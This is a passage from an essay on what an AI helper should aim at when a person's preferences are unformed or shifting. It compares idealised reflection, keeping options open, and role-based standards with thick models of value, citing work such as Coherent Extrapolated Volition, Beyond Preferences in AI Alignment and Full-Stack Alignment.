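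Epistemic integrity seems more useful, because a program can follow it without knowing what the person wants or will want. It rules out lying to her about Q whether or not she has ranked P against Q, but it still allows a campaign to influence her using only carefully selected truths.

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its first test. This is a little unfair, since ParetoUD recommends doing nothing only when no other plan is better by some set of tastes and at least as good by all the rest. They present their own proposal as a sketch and don't specify how to measure each quantity or where to set the limits. They also concede that designers still have to decide which changes in a person count as improvements. People have given at least three kinds of answer to that question.

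### What she would want on reflection

One answer is to aim for what the person would want if she were better informed and had thought things through. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Roughly, a powerful machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, and act where those wishes agree. Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged reward, because it lets one set of tastes override all others.

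This aim is attractive for hidden preferences. If the job-seeker wants job A only because she has misread the contract, an adviser respects her preference by acting on what she would want after rereading it. The same applies to the woman who gave up swimming after one bad day. In each case, further information leads to an answer that already depends on what the person is like.

The main objection is that the conclusion a person reaches through reflection can depend on the order in which she considers things. Suppose the job-seeker has two conversations before she decides, one with a friend who is in debt and one with a colleague who regrets missing his children's early years. If she talks to the friend first, she settles on a weight of 0.6 for pay and takes job A. If she talks to the colleague first, she settles on 0.52 and takes job B. She hears the same facts and makes no mistake in either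 case. A program that simulated her reflection would have to choose an order for the conversations, and that choice would determine which job she got.

Joe Carlsmith develops this worry in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). The many ways of idealising a person may produce different values, and her present attitudes may not determine which is correct. He suggests that at some point she may have to decide what to value instead of finding out what an idealised version of her would say.

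*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a related difficulty with correcting someone's preferences. The designer has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting influence, and the person's own preferences don't settle this. Somebody has to bring in a view about good reasoning or a good life from outside those preferences.

Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement partly answers the objection. The program could simulate many routes and act only on results that nearly all of them share. In the example, she ranks jobs A and B above job C on every route, so the program could safely advise against C. If 60 routes out of 100 led to A and 40 to B, the simulations would show how often she might come to prefer each job, but not that she prefers either one now.

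Relying on a simulation also raises the question of whose decision it would be. On Rizzo's account, a patient works out what she values partly by giving consent. If the job-seeker would form her preference by committing herself to one life or the other, she has not yet made that commitment, even if a simulation predicts it accurately.

### Keeping her options open

Sugden judges economic arrangements by how much opportunity they give people for voluntary transactions, rather than by how well they satisfy people's preferences. He presents this version of normative economics as broadly continuous with Buchanan's. He argues that the experiments of behavioural economics don't undermine it, because it doesn't require people's choices to be consistent.

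Buchanan complained that economists address their recommendations to an imagined benevolent despot with the power and desire to do whatever makes society best off. Such a despot needs to know what people really want, and an economist who finds their choices inconsistent is tempted to decide for them. Sugden takes from Buchanan a first-person idea of liberty, summed up in the words "Don't tread on me" on an American revolutionary flag. A person can demand this liberty without showing that she will use it well.

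The idea suits unformed preferences because an adviser can follow it even when the person has no ranking of the options. He can tell the job-seeker about both jobs, ask the employers to wait and leave the decision to her. He needn't assume, as Kreps does in his model, that she can already rank the menus. Kanwal and Tran's last constraint has a similar aim, but it applies only to the extent that the program's estimate of what she wants is uncertain. Sugden would want her to have the opportunity even if everyone knew what she would do with it.

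The main objection is that a helper can change what someone wants without removing any option. The campaign for Q leaves P on the menu at the same price, so it passes a test based only on the menu. Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, but he has the same opportunities whichever one the manager puts at the front.

This matters more when a single assistant chooses what a person sees than in an ordinary market, where Joe can eat somewhere else and rival sellers have a reason to tell him about their food. A program that searches ten thousand jobs has to show some of them first, and the others are real opportunities only if the person can find them. One could extend Sugden's test to cover access to rival advisers and honest descriptions, but would then have to judge which descriptions are fair.

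Opportunities can also conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She loses the opportunity to bind herself if the assistant obeys, and the opportunity to change her mind if it refuses. The assistant can't work out which of these matters more by counting her opportunities.

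### Roles and values in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should aim for AI systems that meet the standards suited to their social roles, rather than aim at a person's preferences. On this view, preferences are a poor foundation because they change, depend on context and come from a person's reasons and values. A program that does one narrow task should meet the standards for that task, and a general assistant should try to act as a good assistant ought to. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on its standards.

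This would change current practice considerably. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They selected papers that cite four influential works, three of them on training with human feedback, so the sample probably leans towards researchers who work with preferences.

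Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that when an RLHF annotator picks the better of two answers, she is usually judging which is the better answer of its kind, by standards such as accuracy or politeness, and not revealing what she wants for herself. If they are right, some of the gaps in annotators' preferences matter less than they seemed to. An annotator may have no personal preference between two explanations of photosynthesis and still know which one a good teacher would give.

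A helper can follow the standards of a role even when the person's preference is unformed. A good careers adviser describes both jobs accurately, says so if an employer is paying him, doesn't hurry the job-seeker without reason and lets her decide. He can do all of this before she has ranked the jobs. The same standards would forbid a misleading campaign for Q, whatever the woman preferred before and after it.

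*Full-Stack Alignment*, which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, calls for richer descriptions of values, or *thick models of value*. A preference ranking records that someone prefers one thing to another, but not why. Edelman and colleagues want a model to include the reasons, so that it distinguishes a lasting value from a passing fashion or an addiction. If a user says she wants to be healthier, an assistant might find out whether she is hoping for energy and enjoyment before trying to improve her blood test results.

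They describe a method called *Moral Graph Elicitation*, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. It has two steps:

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who began by citing the Bible might, after reflection, attend to whether the girl can talk to mentors she trusts.
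2. People then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another in that situation. The judgements form a graph, from which a program can pick out the values that people consider wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that the process can help settle disagreements, but weaker evidence that people already held the values they expressed in the interviews, because an interviewer who asks someone to reflect may help construct the answer. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that, in a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they accepted.

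Thick models offer a way to judge changes in what someone wants. On one account that Edelman and colleagues discuss, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or an omission. On another, a new value improves on two conflicting values if it explains when each should come first, as respect for the listener may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. The woman's new taste would correct an omission if she came to value Q at 9 because she learned to hear things in opera that she had been missing, but not if the program had merely shown her Q next to pictures of glamorous people. The figures 5, 3, 1 and 9 are the same in both cases, so a program that has only the figures can't distinguish the two changes.

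This test is less useful when a preference forms where there was none before. The choir member had no earlier view for a later one to correct. If she comes to love harmony, she can give good reasons for it, and she could have given equally good reasons for loving the tune. The test can rule out bad ways of forming her taste, but either preference would pass.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical. They also say it is an open question how to tell whether an AI system is helping someone think through a decision or subtly manipulating her.

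Wang replies to the proposal that norms should replace preferences by arguing that norms can be incommensurable too. Suppose the job-seeker asks her adviser which job he would take. Candour is a reason to tell her, but his answer may decide the matter, so respect for her independence is a reason not to. He may be unable to rank these reasons, even as equal, just as she cannot rank the two jobs.

The reply shows that roles don't remove hard choices. But a professional body can settle the adviser's hard choice by adopting a rule, whereas it can't settle whether she prefers job A. The rule could allow advisers to give a personal opinion when a client asks for it, as long as they also explain the case for the other option. It may be somewhat arbitrary, but advisers would know what to do and clients would know what to expect.
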